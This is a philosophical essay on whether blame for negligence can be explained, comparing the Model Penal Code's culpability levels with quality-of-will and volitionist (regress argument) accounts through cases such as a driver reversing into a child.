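# Whether Culpable Negligence Expresses Insufficient Regard for Others

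## What negligence is and why blame for it is disputed

A person acts negligently when she takes an unreasonable risk of harming someone without noticing the risk, although she should have noticed it. People constantly blame one another for this at home, at work, and in court, but philosophers of moral responsibility have found the blame hard to explain. Matt King's *The Problem with Negligence* (2009) illustrates the difficulty with this case. Nate, tired from waking early, is backing out of his driveway, thinking about the day's meetings and partly distracted by a radio commercial. He doesn't see a child walking to school, hits him, and breaks his leg.

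Nate did not want to hurt anybody. He did not know that the child was there or realize that he was failing to look. Nothing in the story suggests that he is a habitually careless driver. His negligence does not depend on the broken leg, since King also counts a driver who backs out without looking and hits nothing as negligent.

King admits that this use of the word is partly stipulated. People would ordinarily also call a landlord "negligent" if he knew about a rotten stair and kept putting off the repair, but he is reckless, because he noticed the risk and disregarded it. The difficulty concerns people like Nate, who did not notice the risk.

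### Negligence among the other kinds of fault

The most exact definitions come from criminal law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, wrote the *Model Penal Code* for state legislatures to copy. Its scheme of four guilty mental states dates from 1962, and Antill (2022) describes it as dominant in American criminal law. The drafters wanted legislatures to drop older words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, according to the notes in Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*. Section 2.02 replaces them with four terms, listed here from most to least culpable.

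| Kind of fault | State of mind about the harm | The same driveway |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing it is the person's conscious object | A driver reverses in order to hit the child |
| Knowledge | She is aware that it is practically certain | A driver wants only to get to work, and reverses knowing that the child is right behind the wheels |
| Recklessness | She consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | A driver remembers that children pass at this hour, cannot see behind him, and backs out hoping for the best |
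| Negligence | She is unaware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and should be aware | Nate |

Recklessness differs from knowledge in degree, since the reckless driver is aware of a serious chance of harm rather than a near certainty. A negligent driver may put the child in exactly the same danger as a reckless one, but without being aware of it.

The drafters also required a "gross deviation" for both of the lower kinds. A reckless person's decision to go ahead must fall far below the conduct of a law-abiding person in her situation. A negligent person never made such a decision, so the drafters applied the test to her failure to perceive the risk, which must be "a gross deviation from the standard of care that a reasonable person would observe". The comparison takes into account the nature and purpose of what she was doing and the circumstances known to her, so it matters whether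 Nate knew that children walk to school past his house. Because the deviation must be gross, small slips stay out of the criminal courts, and it is not obvious that a tired man's few seconds of inattention would count as gross. New Jersey's legislature adopted the same wording and added that this meaning of negligence is separate from the standards in civil cases (Justia, *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes*). A civil court could therefore order Nate to pay for the leg even if no criminal court would convict him.

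Negligence also differs from plain accident. Santiago Amaya, in *Negligence*, illustrates the difference with a case adapted from a psychology experiment. Annie invites a friend to lunch, he warns her that he is allergic to peanuts, and she ends up frying the chicken in peanut oil. If she remembers the allergy, knows what the oil is and uses it anyway because lunch is late, she is reckless. If instead her roommate has refilled the olive oil bottle with peanut oil by mistake, and nothing available to Annie points to the danger, she is not at fault, even though she could easily have checked and avoided the harm. But if the roommate has done this several times before, Annie should have checked, and her failure to do so is negligence. It is also negligence if she forgets the allergy by the time she cooks, or remembers it but doesn't connect peanuts with peanut oil.

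Whether a harm is an accident or negligence thus depends on the information within the person's reach, and a preventable harm can still be an accident. Section 2.03(3) of the Code, reprinted in the Open Casebook, has a matching rule for results. The harm that occurs must be within the risk the negligent person should have been aware of. It may happen to a different victim or be milder than was likely, and it may come about in an unexpected way if it is the same kind of harm and not too remote. If Nate's car had set off an explosion in a buried pipe that nobody knew about, he would still have backed out carelessly, but he would not have negligently caused the explosion.

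### The puzzle

Three claims about Nate each look right, and they do not sit well together.

1. In the clearest cases of blame, the person consciously chose the harm or the risk, and that choice is part of what makes her blameworthy.
2. Negligence consists in the absence of any such conscious element.
3. Nate is to blame for the child's injury.

King supports the first claim by pointing out that someone who decides to stab a man and then does it is responsible partly because he acted intentionally and with full awareness. The most common excuses, "I didn't mean to" and "I didn't know," deny the intention or the awareness, and Nate can truthfully offer both. The second claim follows from the definition. The experiments that Amaya reviews suggest that most people accept the third. Participants hold careless people responsible, though less so than people who do wrong on purpose, and often think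 that they deserve punishment or owe compensation. Amaya cautions that many of the stories in these experiments leave open whether the character had noticed the risk, so some of the blame may have been for recklessness. Still, if the third claim is true, something other than a conscious choice must make Nate responsible for the injury, and it is not clear what.

King himself gives up the third claim. He compares Nate with Lenny, who gets up for a soda during a film at a friend's house, where people are lying all over the floor, and treads on someone's hand because he is watching the screen. King thinks most of us would excuse Lenny. We say that Nate should have looked. If this means that it would have been better had he looked, the same is true of Lenny. If it means that Nate fell short of a standard of care, so did Lenny, who was stepping over people. The only real difference King finds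 is in the expected harm, which is the size of the possible injury weighted by its probability. Careless driving can kill, while a careless step bruises a hand. Similarly, shooting carelessly at soda cans risks far more harm in the middle of Manhattan than in the middle of Montana.

King does not think that expected harm can make a person responsible who otherwise would not be. A woman who beats an enemy with a baseball bat does something much worse than a woman who humiliates an enemy by pulling down her pants, but the two are equally responsible for what they do. He concludes that negligence is inadvertence with high stakes and that neither Nate nor Lenny is responsible for the result.

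The argument depends heavily on the verdict about Lenny. Someone who thinks Lenny is slightly to blame and owes his friend a real apology can accept every step of the comparison and conclude that both men are responsible, Nate for something more serious. King replies that this view would still need an explanation that covers both careless and deliberate wrongs. He adds that it would be hard to square with how praise works, since a person who does good inadvertently earns none.

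### Direct and derivative blame

Philosophers usually place two conditions on responsibility for an action. The control condition concerns freedom, or whether the person had enough control over what she did. The epistemic condition concerns what she knew. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, so that she falls and breaks an arm. For John to be blameworthy, it seems he must be aware of what he is doing, what makes it wrong, what may follow and, on some accounts, that he could do something else. If he thought the button was a light switch, he appears to have an excuse.

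In Nate's case, the epistemic condition is in doubt, since nobody forced his foot onto the pedal. But the two conditions are not entirely separate. A driver cannot deliberately steer around a child he has not noticed, and for this kind of reason some theorists treat the epistemic condition as part of the control condition.

John's excuse is weaker if his ignorance is his own doing, for example because he threw away the instruction booklet unread when the gym hired him, or ignored a warning sign above the button. Philosophers handle such cases by distinguishing direct from derivative blame. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, blame is direct when the person meets all the conditions on responsibility at the time of the act, and derivative when she fails one of them at that time but met it at some suitable earlier time. Explaining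 blame by going back to the earlier time is called tracing.

In King's example of tracing, Sven gets drunk at a bar and hits a car while driving home, injuring all four people in it. By then he is too drunk to have the awareness that responsibility normally requires, but he is still to blame because he chose to keep drinking. This kind of tracing works only if Sven was responsible for the earlier act and that act caused his later incapacity.

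Criminal law has a rough counterpart to tracing. Under section 2.08(2) of the Code, where recklessness is enough for an offence, it does not matter that a defendant who got himself drunk was unaware of a risk he would have noticed sober. A prosecutor need not show that the defendant gave any thought to a crash when he ordered the drinks, whereas philosophers who rely on tracing disagree about how precisely he must have foreseen the harm.

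Nate's negligence doesn't seem to trace back to any earlier fault. He did not choose to think about his meetings, and although he turned on the radio, he did not choose to be distracted by it. He may have gone to bed in good time and been groggy anyway, without realising it. If one of these still looks like an earlier fault, King changes the story so that Nate is wide awake and a sunrise or a bird catches his eye. The child is just as badly hurt, and Nate is just as negligent. Theories of blame disagree most about this kind of case, called pure negligence, in which no earlier knowing fault lies behind the negligence. A driver who set off knowing that he could barely keep his eyes open would be a much easier case, because everyone could blame him for that decision.

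### What "to blame" can mean

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "responsible." The philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two senses of it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains. In the attributability sense, a person is responsible for conduct that reflects her own values and so shows something about what she stands for. In the accountability sense, others may hold her to a demand and respond adversely, for instance with resentment, when she fails to meet it. Adverse treatment raises questions of fairness, such as whether she had a reasonable chance to do better. Watson allowed that a man raised in squalor and cruelty might act from his own values, and that we might still have reason to moderate our blame because his upbringing made decent standards so hard to acquire.

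Watson's case shows attributability without full accountability. Negligence may involve accountability without attributability, since the child's parents might fairly resent Nate and demand that he answer for the injury even if his failure to look shows nothing about his values. Someone who thinks blame is basically a response to a person's values will deny this, while someone who thinks it rests on a fair opportunity to do better may accept it, even if they agree on every fact about that morning.

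Nate's case raises three separate questions: whether he is to blame for the injury, what his lapse shows about him, and whether anyone should punish him or make him pay. The lapse may show that he tires easily or that the radio distracts him, neither of which is a moral failing, or it may show that other people's safety matters too little to him. The law often settles the third question without settling the other two. Under section 2.02(3) of the Code, a criminal statute that does not specify a mental state requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness, so negligence is a crime only where a legislature has provided for it. For minor offences that the Code classes as violations, a court can generally impose a penalty without proof of any fault. Civil courts have ordered careless people to compensate their victims since the middle of the nineteenth century. King would still snap "Watch where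 you're going!" at Lenny, to reinforce the standard of care, while denying that Lenny is responsible for the sore hand.

There are three main views on whether Nate is to blame. On the Quality-of-will view, he is blameworthy only if his failure to look expresses ill will or too little regard for other people. On the Awareness view, often called volitionism, he is blameworthy only if he knew of the risk, either at the wheel or at an earlier point that led to the lapse. Its defenders use a regress argument, which looks further and further back for a knowing fault, to conclude that far fewer people are to blame than we suppose. On the Capacity view, he is blameworthy if he should and could have noticed the child, even if he cared enough. This claim is hardest to defend in the case of devoted parents who forget a child in a hot car.

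## The view that negligence shows too little regard for others

Defenders of the Quality-of-will view often start from P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson notes that if someone trod on his hand by accident while trying to help, it might hurt just as much as if they did it in contemptuous disregard. But he would resent the contemptuous act in a way that he would not resent the accident. He called responses like resentment "reactive attitudes" and described them as "essentially reactions to the quality of others' wills towards us". The philosophers Gunnemyr and Touborg trace the quality-of-will approach to this idea.

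King's Lenny, who trod on a friend's hand because he was watching the film, falls between Strawson's two men. He was not helping anyone, and he felt no contempt for the people on the floor. On the Quality-of-will view, his friend's resentment is fitting only if Lenny kept his eyes on the screen because he cared too little about other people's hands.

Randolph Clarke argues against the view in *Accounting for Failure*. As he describes it, the view counts a person's will as objectionable if she desires, values or cares about something too little or something else too much, or if the balance among these attitudes is wrong. Clarke quotes Gideon Rosen as saying that almost everyone who understands responsibility in Strawson's way accepts that blame requires an objectionable pattern of concern, though Clarke doubts that Strawson himself did.

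The view offers a simple answer to the puzzle about Nate, the tired driver who backed into a child. A deliberate wrongdoer's choice matters because it shows how little she cared about the victim's interests, and a person can show the same thing without choosing anything. If Nate failed to look because he cares little about other people's children, the parents resent an attitude he really has, even though he never thought about the risk. If he cares as much as anyone should and missed the child anyway, they are wrong about him. The view also explains why "I didn't know" is usually a good excuse. Ignorance usually means that the harm did not come from the person's attitude to the victim, but it is no excuse when that attitude caused the ignorance.

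### Regard as a kind of desire

This answer needs an account of what it is to care enough. In *Moral Worth*, Nomy Arpaly approaches the question through praise, using Kant's example of a grocer who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. He does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right, so he earns no moral credit. A person deserves praise when she does the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and the deeper the concern that moved her, the more praise she deserves.

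Arpaly treats moral concern as an intrinsic desire, a desire for something for its own sake. Andrew Ingram, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Klutzy*, applies her work to criminal negligence and illustrates the definition with a woman who visits her sick uncle in hospital. The woman shows moral concern if she wants to cheer him up or to do what is right, but not if she is hoping for an expensive Christmas present.

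The desire must be for what actually makes acts right, whatever the person believes about morality. Arpaly imagines Ron, a Jewish extremist who would like to kill Tamara and holds back only because he thinks it wrong to kill a fellow Jew. Ron follows his conscience and does the right thing, but the fact that Tamara is a person does not move him at all. Huckleberry Finn believes that helping Jim escape from slavery is stealing and resolves to turn him in, but finds that he can't. On Arpaly's reading, Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself, so he deserves praise for an act that he thinks is wrong. These cases suggest that people can be mistaken about their own regard for others. Even if Nate sincerely says that he would never want to hurt a child, that does not settle how much weight he gives to children's safety.

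Wrong acts can go with different attitudes. In one of Arpaly's examples, Jeanne is rude to Joseph and hurts his feelings. If she comes from a culture where people say "shut up" freely and nobody minds, she has hurt him by accident. If she has had a long day and says whatever comes into her head, she is to blame, because the likelihood of hurting him should have stopped her and did not. Arpaly calls this a lack of good will. If Jeanne enjoys making people suffer, she acts out of ill will, and she is more to blame for the same words. Ill will means being moved by what makes the act wrong. Careless people usually show at most a lack of good will, since someone who has not noticed a danger is seldom trying to bring it about.

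Blame also depends on how much concern it would have taken to act well. Arpaly points out that it takes much less indifference to be uncharitable while grieving than while cheerful, so grief is a partial excuse. She suggests that morality may have required people to hide Jews from the Nazis, but that those who didn't were hardly blameworthy, because hiding them took a degree of concern that very few people have. The same reasoning should apply to vigilance. Nate shows almost nothing about himself by staying in his seat if only an extraordinarily devoted driver would have got out and walked round the car, but he shows more by not glancing in the mirror if anyone with ordinary concern would have done so.

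Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder developed the account further in their book *In Praise of Desire* (2014). According to its reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they hold that good will consists of intrinsic desires for the right ends, conceived in the right way, and that moral indifference is enough to make someone blameworthy. They think that to desire something is for the brain's reward system to treat it as a reward, and that a push to act and a feeling of pleasure are not essential. If they are right, no single act settles how much a person cares, since she can have a strong desire and fail to act on it.

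Addiction is a problem for Arpaly and Schroeder's view. Addictive drugs stimulate the reward system artificially, so an addict's desire for the drug can far exceed her desire to do right, and their view implies that she is a model of the bad agent. But most of us judge a parent who leaves small children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine a little less harshly than one who does it to watch a football match. Arpaly and Schroeder reply that habit drives much of what addicts do, and that addicts' cravings are out of proportion to the real strength of their desires. The reviewer is not convinced, because tics are purely habitual and fairly easy to stop once a person notices them, and nobody thinks better of cruelty because it has become a habit. He suggests instead that addicts have an excuse because their desires overwhelm their self-control. If so, blame depends on what a person could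 manage as well as on what she wanted, which a defender of the Quality-of-will view would rather not concede.

### How a failure to notice can express indifference

Arpaly describes three fallible signs of how much a person cares about something. One is motivation, since the more she cares, the more it takes to stop her from acting on that concern. Another is emotion, such as guilt at the thought of doing wrong or anger at news of an atrocity. The third is what she notices. A bird-lover will notice a bird on the roof that someone indifferent to birds may miss, and a person who cares about others is more likely to see that somebody is in distress or that a joke will offend. Other things being equal, a person who often overlooks danger to others probably cares less about them than one who usually spots it.

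All of this can happen without anyone thinking about it. Ingram gives Arpaly's examples of people who act for reasons without deliberating, such as a quarterback in play or a walker who shifts her path to avoid a tree. The walker goes round the tree because she believes it is there and doesn't want to hit it, though she doesn't decide to.

King, whose 2009 article denied that careless people are responsible for the harm they do, argues in *The Boundaries of Negligence* (2021) that a negligent person doesn't care enough about some relevant moral aim. He draws on the psychological idea that one mental process keeps attention on the task and suppresses distractions, while another monitors the surroundings for anything important enough to interrupt. If Nate's eyes never turned towards the child, he had seen nothing that could interrupt him, and King would call this pure inadvertence. But if Nate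 took in a small moving figure at the edge of the mirror and his mind suppressed it in favour of the day's meetings, then on King's account he gave the child too little weight, although he was never conscious of doing so. This is not conclusive, because his mind might instead have dropped the glimpse if it was faint or he was exhausted.

Forgetting raises the same issue. In a well-known example from the philosopher Angela Smith, a person forgets a close friend's birthday. The person did not choose to forget, but it seems natural for her to apologise and for the friend to mind. Smith argues that we are responsible for such lapses because what we notice and remember depends on what we judge to be important. In *On the Blameworthiness of Forgetting*, Bernecker explains that a forgotten birthday hurts because people expect to be remembered by those to whom they matter, so a forgotten partner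 takes the lapse as evidence that she is not important enough.

The birthday example is especially favourable to the Quality-of-will view. Bernecker distinguishes cases in which the forgetting is itself the harm from cases in which it leads to some further harm, such as a baby's heatstroke in a parked car. The friend's complaint is that she seems to matter too little, so if she became convinced that she mattered a great deal, she would have little left to complain about. Nate's victim would still have a broken leg, and the victim's parents could believe everything Nate said about his concern for children and still think that Nate should have looked.

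People who notice what others need can also have too little regard for them. Arpaly compares a person who doesn't see that his clothes clash with one who sees it but doesn't care enough to keep a matching set. Her moral example of the second failing is Mary, who knows she promised to return a friend's book but doesn't go to the post office because it is freezing outside. In criminal law terms, Mary is closer to recklessness, and a person who never sees that anyone needs anything is closer to negligence. Arpaly adds that the two failings are hard to tell apart and often occur together. People wonder whether a spouse doesn't see the dust on the floor or doesn't mind it, and the answer may be both, because someone who doesn't mind dust stops looking for it.

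Being distracted usually reduces blame without removing it. In an example from Arpaly's earlier book *Unprincipled Virtue*, which Ingram retells, John is arguing heatedly about the stock market and absent-mindedly pockets your pen. If he had been paying attention, his concern for your property would have stopped him, so he is less to blame than someone who takes a pen with full awareness. His friend Tim would have taken the pen even if he had been paying attention. Distraction did not block any better motive in him, so he is just as blameworthy when distracted as when alert.

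When testing for negligence, it is more useful to ask whether the person would have noticed the danger if he had cared more than to ask what he would have done if he had noticed it. Almost anyone would brake for a child they had seen. Nate certainly would have, which shows that he cares enough to brake but not whether he cares enough to look.

In *The Problem of Pure Negligence* (2021), Rosen holds that a negligent act expresses an insufficiently good will when the fact that the person has such a will plays some causal role in her conduct. Showing that a careless driver is callous is therefore not enough. If a callous driver fails to see a child because the sun is in his eyes, and anyone else would have too, his callousness played no part in the accident.

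### Telling indifference from illness

Legal theorists have used this view to defend the crime of negligence against the charge that it punishes blameless people. R. A. Duff, one of two whom Ingram discusses, holds that a person is culpable when her action embodies a practical attitude of indifference to others, whether or not she was aware of the risk. By a practical attitude he means one that shapes what she does, rather than a thought she has while doing it. His example is a man on trial for rape who really believed that the woman consented. Duff asks whether the man showed proper respect for her rights in forming that belief and acting on it. Ingram adds that if contempt for women kept him from seeing that she did not consent, his act expressed that contempt even though the thought never occurred to him.

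Peter Westen turns the idea into a test for juries. Jurors would imagine a person who has all the defendant's physical, psychological and emotional traits but fully respects the interests the statute protects, and ask what he would have thought or felt in the same situation. Ingram proposes a similar test based on adequate moral concern rather than respect for the statute's values. He would keep the Model Penal Code's requirement of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, but his test would replace the Code's comparison to the care a reasonable person would take.

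He applies the test to C. D. Pepsi, who owns an oil refinery, has diabetes and a weak memory, and slept badly after drinking coffee late the night before. At a morning meeting he and his subordinates decide to lay off a quarter of the kerosene department. It does not occur to Pepsi that this will endanger the remaining workers, and five of them die in an explosion. Jurors would have to imagine someone with the same diabetes, weak memory and lack of sleep who cared properly about the workers' lives.

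The verdict depends on why Pepsi missed the danger. Suppose he was thinking about the savings, and it never struck him that the workers' safety was worth asking about. Someone in his condition who cared about them would have asked how the cuts would affect the plant and learned of the danger. Pepsi missed it because he was indifferent, so the jury should convict. Now suppose the demands of his diabetes distracted him so badly that he could barely follow the discussion. Someone in that state who cared about the workers would also have failed to ask, so the jury should acquit. In both cases Pepsi makes the same decision at the same meeting and is equally unaware of the risk.

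Jurors should give the imagined person a defendant's blindness or clumsiness, but not his selfishness, greed, arrogance or racial hatred, because these consist in caring too little about others or wishing them harm. They should also leave out his moral opinions, such as a belief that self-interest is the highest good. They should normally include his factual beliefs, such as how much pressure a furnace can stand, unless a properly concerned owner would have corrected them. They should include his tiredness unless a concerned person would have taken precautions against becoming tired. This last exception resembles tracing, but it leads back to an earlier lack of concern, and the person need not have known at the time that he was doing anything wrong.

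Ingram takes from Arpaly the explanation that illness excuses a lapse when the lapse does not come from the content of the person's attitudes towards others. A soprano's high note can shatter a glass whether she is singing about love or about her country, and some conditions likewise affect behaviour regardless of what the person believes or wants. A woman with low blood sugar may fail to offer her seat to an old man with arthritis without being indifferent to him, and a depressed person may fail to return a friend's wave because the illness saps her motivation for everything. The fact that these conditions are physical is not enough to explain why they excuse, because if the mind is part of the physical world, contempt for one's friends is a state of the brain too.

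Nate's grogginess fits this pattern easily. His thoughts about the meetings have content, but that content is morally neutral, and Ingram allows neutral states to excuse. Nate is therefore excused if a properly concerned person who was just as groggy and preoccupied would also have missed the child.

However, the comparison may have no definite answer when a lapse lasts only a few seconds. A caring driver as tired as Nate would presumably see the child on most mornings and miss him on a few. Even if jurors conclude that she would probably have seen him, Nate may not have missed him through lack of concern, since this could have been one of the mornings when she would have missed him too. Pepsi is easier to judge because he had a whole meeting in which to ask an obvious question. The test works best for neglect that goes on for some time and worst for brief slips, which are the hardest cases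 of pure negligence. King similarly objects that a single lapse is poor evidence of how much someone cares.

Another objection is that people do not control how much they care, so we cannot fairly blame them for caring too little. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan, who think that only conscious risk-taking is culpable, raise this objection against Westen. Ingram thinks Westen invites it by separating faults that a person can control from faults that he cannot. Ingram would rather follow Arpaly, who accepts that nobody chooses her own desires and values but holds that a person can be responsible without choosing them, as long as she can respond to reasons.

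Ingram also tries to use Ferzan's own position against her. She holds that the only control a responsible person needs is a general capacity to be guided by reason. But people often respond to reasons without thinking about them, so he sees no ground for excluding every negligent act. Ferzan could answer that a danger cannot guide someone who has not noticed it. Ingram recognises that the dispute depends on whether someone must be aware of a risk before her failure to respond to it can count against her. He thinks not, because a more caring person would have noticed the risk. Defenders of the Quality-of-will view also disagree with one another on this question.

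### Whether the person must know the facts

Some of them think that a person's act shows her regard for others only if she knew the facts that made it wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes being aware that an act is wrong from being aware of the features that make it wrong, and cites Elizabeth Harman and Matthew Talbert among those who think the second is the kind that matters. In the treadmill example, John needs to believe that pressing the button will hurt Mary, but not that hurting her is wrong. This condition is less demanding than the one most volitionists impose, and it does not excuse someone who knowingly hurts people and sincerely thinks it permissible. It still excuses Nate, because he was not aware that he was about to hit anyone.

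It makes sense to require this kind of awareness because when someone knows that her act will hurt a person and goes ahead, we can see how she weighed the hurt against what she wanted. If she did not know, she never weighed the hurt at all. Talbert therefore suspects that people who blame a well-meaning agent for an omission often read into it an indifference that she does not have.

Smith, by contrast, allows blame for failures to notice, and so does Gunnar Björnsson. Björnsson mainly asks whether a person's lack of concern explains the bad result in a normal way. It can do this by leading her to choose badly or by leading her not to look, and he sees no reason to count only bad choices. Arpaly takes the same view in her treatment of the absent-minded pen thief, at least in *Unprincipled Virtue*.

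Smith's claim is also more modest than it may sound. According to Clarke, she thinks that calling someone responsible for something means that the person is open to whatever responses it makes appropriate. Which responses those are is a separate question. A friend who forgot a birthday might be responsible in this sense and owe no more than an apologetic phone call.

Smith and Björnsson seem to have the stronger argument. Nobody weighs every risk consciously, and much of the difference between considerate and inconsiderate people is in what occurs to them. A man who never notices that his guests are cold treats them worse than one who does, and it would be odd if he escaped all criticism because he was too self-absorbed to notice. On the Harman and Talbert requirement, the more thoroughly a person ignores others, the fewer of her acts we can blame her for. Talbert's suspicion is still a reasonable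 warning about particular cases, since it is easy to assume that an inattentive person is indifferent when she is only tired.

### What the view has to give up

Even in its more inclusive form, the view excuses many people whom most of us would blame. In one of Clarke's cases, Ann is driving an unfamiliar route to a friend's house. She is sober, keeps to the speed limit and is watching the road, but she has just solved a problem at work that had bothered her for days. She misses a stop sign and hits another car, killing a passenger. Clarke says we need not suppose she cares too little about safety or too much about her work. She wanted to drive safely and failed to. If this description is right, a defender of the Quality-of-will view has to say she is not to blame for the death.

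One way to soften this is to say that Ann must still answer for what she did. Julie Tannenbaum, whose position Clarke discusses, calls such cases "mere moral failure". A person fails to meet an obligation, but not because of her attitude to others or any other blameworthy trait. According to Tannenbaum, she is responsible for the failure, may have to make amends, and may rightly feel bad. But she has not acted wrongly, and what she should feel is not guilt but something we have no name for. Tannenbaum's proposal explains why Ann should not treat the death as no concern of hers. But if it is right, the dead passenger's family would have to accept that Ann did nothing wrong, which many people would find hard to believe.

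Some legal theorists conclude that no single account can justify blame for all negligence. *Punishing the Awkward, the Stupid, the Weak, and the Selfish* lists five standard grounds for blaming someone who failed to notice a risk, including a defect of character that explains the failure and an unexercised capacity to notice. Each ground justifies blame in some cases, but none covers every case that people intuitively count as negligence. A defender of the Quality-of-will view can accept this and say that we should stop blaming people in the cases her view doesn't cover. The fewer lapses come from a lack of regard, the more this would change ordinary practice.

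In later work, Rosen argues that a negligent person's conscious choices may give everyone's interests their proper weight while motives she is unaware of affect what she does. His main examples involve implicit bias, meaning prejudice that operates without the person's knowledge. A doctor might sincerely intend to treat all her patients alike and still overlook a symptom because an unnoticed prejudice made one patient's complaints seem less serious. Rosen holds that such conduct manifests ill will, because almost any causal connection between a bad will and an act is enough. This extends the Quality-of-will view to many more lapses, including some by people who would be horrified to learn what caused them. It does not extend the view to Ann, as Clarke describes her, because she has no bad will that could have caused her lapse.

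This differs from Rosen's approach in 2004, when, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he advanced a version of the volitionists' regress argument. He held then that a person is blameworthy only if she consciously believed, at the time or earlier, that she was acting wrongly. In the later chapter, he grants that a person's act can express ill will even if she has no such belief and no earlier fault led to the act. But he allows that it may be unclear whether the biased person is culpable, and he attributes the doubt to some further condition on blameworthiness, unrelated to the quality of her will.

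## The view that blame requires awareness of the risk

A woman who poisons a guest is not at fault if someone secretly put arsenic in her sugar bowl, but she is if she routinely keeps arsenic in unlabelled sugar bowls. *On Rosen's MR Skepticism* (2009) uses these cases to introduce Gideon Rosen's principle that a person who acts from ignorance is never directly to blame for the act, so any blame must come from whatever led to the ignorance. Most people would accept this about the sugar bowls. Defenders of the Awareness view, the volitionists, apply the same principle to whatever led to the ignorance, and then to whatever led to that. They conclude that Nate, the tired driver who backed into a child, is probably not to blame at all.

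### The regress argument

Michael Zimmerman published the argument in 1997, and Rosen (2004) and Neil Levy (2011) defended versions of it. The version below is adapted slightly from the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

1. If a person does wrong without being aware that it is wrong, she is to blame for it only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
2. People cannot decide at will what to believe, so she is to blame for her ignorance only if she is to blame for something she earlier did, or failed to do, that caused it.
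3. The same conditions apply to this earlier conduct. She is to blame for it only if she was aware that it was wrong, or was to blame for being unaware.
4. To be aware that something is wrong is to believe consciously, at the time, that it is wrong all things considered.
5. All this holds whether she was ignorant of a fact or of a moral truth.
6. So whenever a person is to blame, she either did something that she consciously believed to be wrong, or did something that resulted from an earlier act of that kind.

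John, for example, started the treadmill under Mary by pressing a button that he thought was a light switch. He was unaware that pressing it was wrong, so by premise 1 he is to blame only if he is to blame for his mistake. He did not choose to make the mistake, so we have to look for something he did or failed to do that caused it. Philosophers call this a "benighting act", a term that goes back to Holly Smith (1983). A benighting act leaves a person unaware that something she does later is wrong.

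Suppose that John threw away the instruction booklet unread when the gym hired him. He could easily have read it, it would have told him what the button did, and a new employee ought to read such things. So he was wrong to throw it away, but he may not have been to blame. If he thought, "I ought to read this, because somebody could get hurt, but I can't be bothered," then he was to blame for throwing it away, and so for his ignorance and for Mary's broken arm. If he mistook the booklet for an advertisement, he was again acting in ignorance, and we have to ask how he came to make that mistake. Perhaps he had skipped the talk in which the manager described the booklet. Then it matters whether he knew that he ought to be there. However many careless things he did, John is to blame for Mary's broken arm only if his ignorance traces back to a moment when he knowingly did wrong.

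Philosophers call acting against one's considered judgment akrasia. Rosen concluded in 2004 that "the only possible locus of original responsibility is an akratic act". The search for original responsibility can end with such an act because, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyone in the debate agrees that it is blameworthy if the person was otherwise responsible. For example, someone who cheats on a partner while consciously thinking that it is wrong cannot plead ignorance.

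The belief need not amount to knowledge. Rosen imagines that Dorfman buys arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar to would-be poisoners and puts it in his wife's tea. The arsenic happens to be real, and she dies. Dorfman had no good reason to trust the chemist, so he did not know that the tea contained arsenic, but his lack of knowledge does not excuse him. Zimmerman goes further and holds that the belief need not even be true. He thinks Huckleberry Finn is blameworthy for helping Jim to escape, because Huck believes he is doing wrong. Arpaly praises Huck for the same act.

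Premise 5 extends the argument to people with bad moral beliefs. Rosen's (1999) notes towards the argument, *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, describe a Sumerian lord who trades in slaves when nobody objects to slavery, and an American father in 1952 who saves for his sons' college education but not his daughters'. Rosen thinks that both act wrongly but that neither is to blame if seeing the wrong would have taken extraordinary insight. This extension matters less for negligence, because careless people such as Nate, who knows that he ought not to run over children, usually have ordinary moral beliefs.

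The notes also contain a case closer to negligence. Ed is walking in the woods and strays onto private land. He could have checked the boundary at the municipal office, but nobody has to do that before a walk, so if he watched for signs and somehow missed them, he has an excuse. Rosen says Ed is to blame if he negligently failed to notice the signs. But under the full regress argument, we can't stop there. If Ed was daydreaming when he passed the signs, he didn't realise he was failing to look for them, and he is to blame for that failure only if it goes back to a knowing fault. The woman with the sugar bowls might also escape blame, if it never struck her that storing arsenic that way was dangerous. In ordinary life we stop at the first piece of carelessness we find, whereas volitionists think the carelessness itself needs explaining.

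### Whether the awareness must be conscious

Many critics accept that blame requires awareness but think premise 4 demands too much of it. Zimmerman defends the premise by arguing that nobody can act on a belief, or in defiance of it, unless she is consciously thinking of it. Otherwise it plays no part in her reasons for acting, and she is not to blame for going against it. Rik Peels replies that beliefs often affect what we do without our thinking about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with someone who goes to the park because he consciously thinks he needs a break from work. He also believes the park is pleasant and that his friends often go there, and these beliefs help explain his choice even if he never thinks about them.

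Peels and Douglas Husak hold that a dormant belief, one that a person has but isn't thinking about, can be enough for blame. Otherwise a babysitter who forgot about a baby's food allergy and fed the baby that food would have an excuse, and people could avoid blame by deliberately not thinking about right and wrong. In Ishtiyaque Haji's example, Tara drinks a third gin and tonic without consciously thinking that it is wrong to get drunk. If someone asked her, she would say that of course she shouldn't, so we can say that she knows full well what she is doing.

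According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levy answers that we can reasonably expect people to do only what they could arrive at by explicit reasoning, and that nobody can reason explicitly from a consideration she is not aware of. If it does not occur to Tara that she should stop drinking, she cannot use that thought in deciding whether to stop. This seems too strict, because we expect drivers to keep to the correct side of the road, and hardly any of them do so by explicit reasoning. Levy later allowed that beliefs outside consciousness can be enough, and required awareness only of the facts that make an act morally significant.

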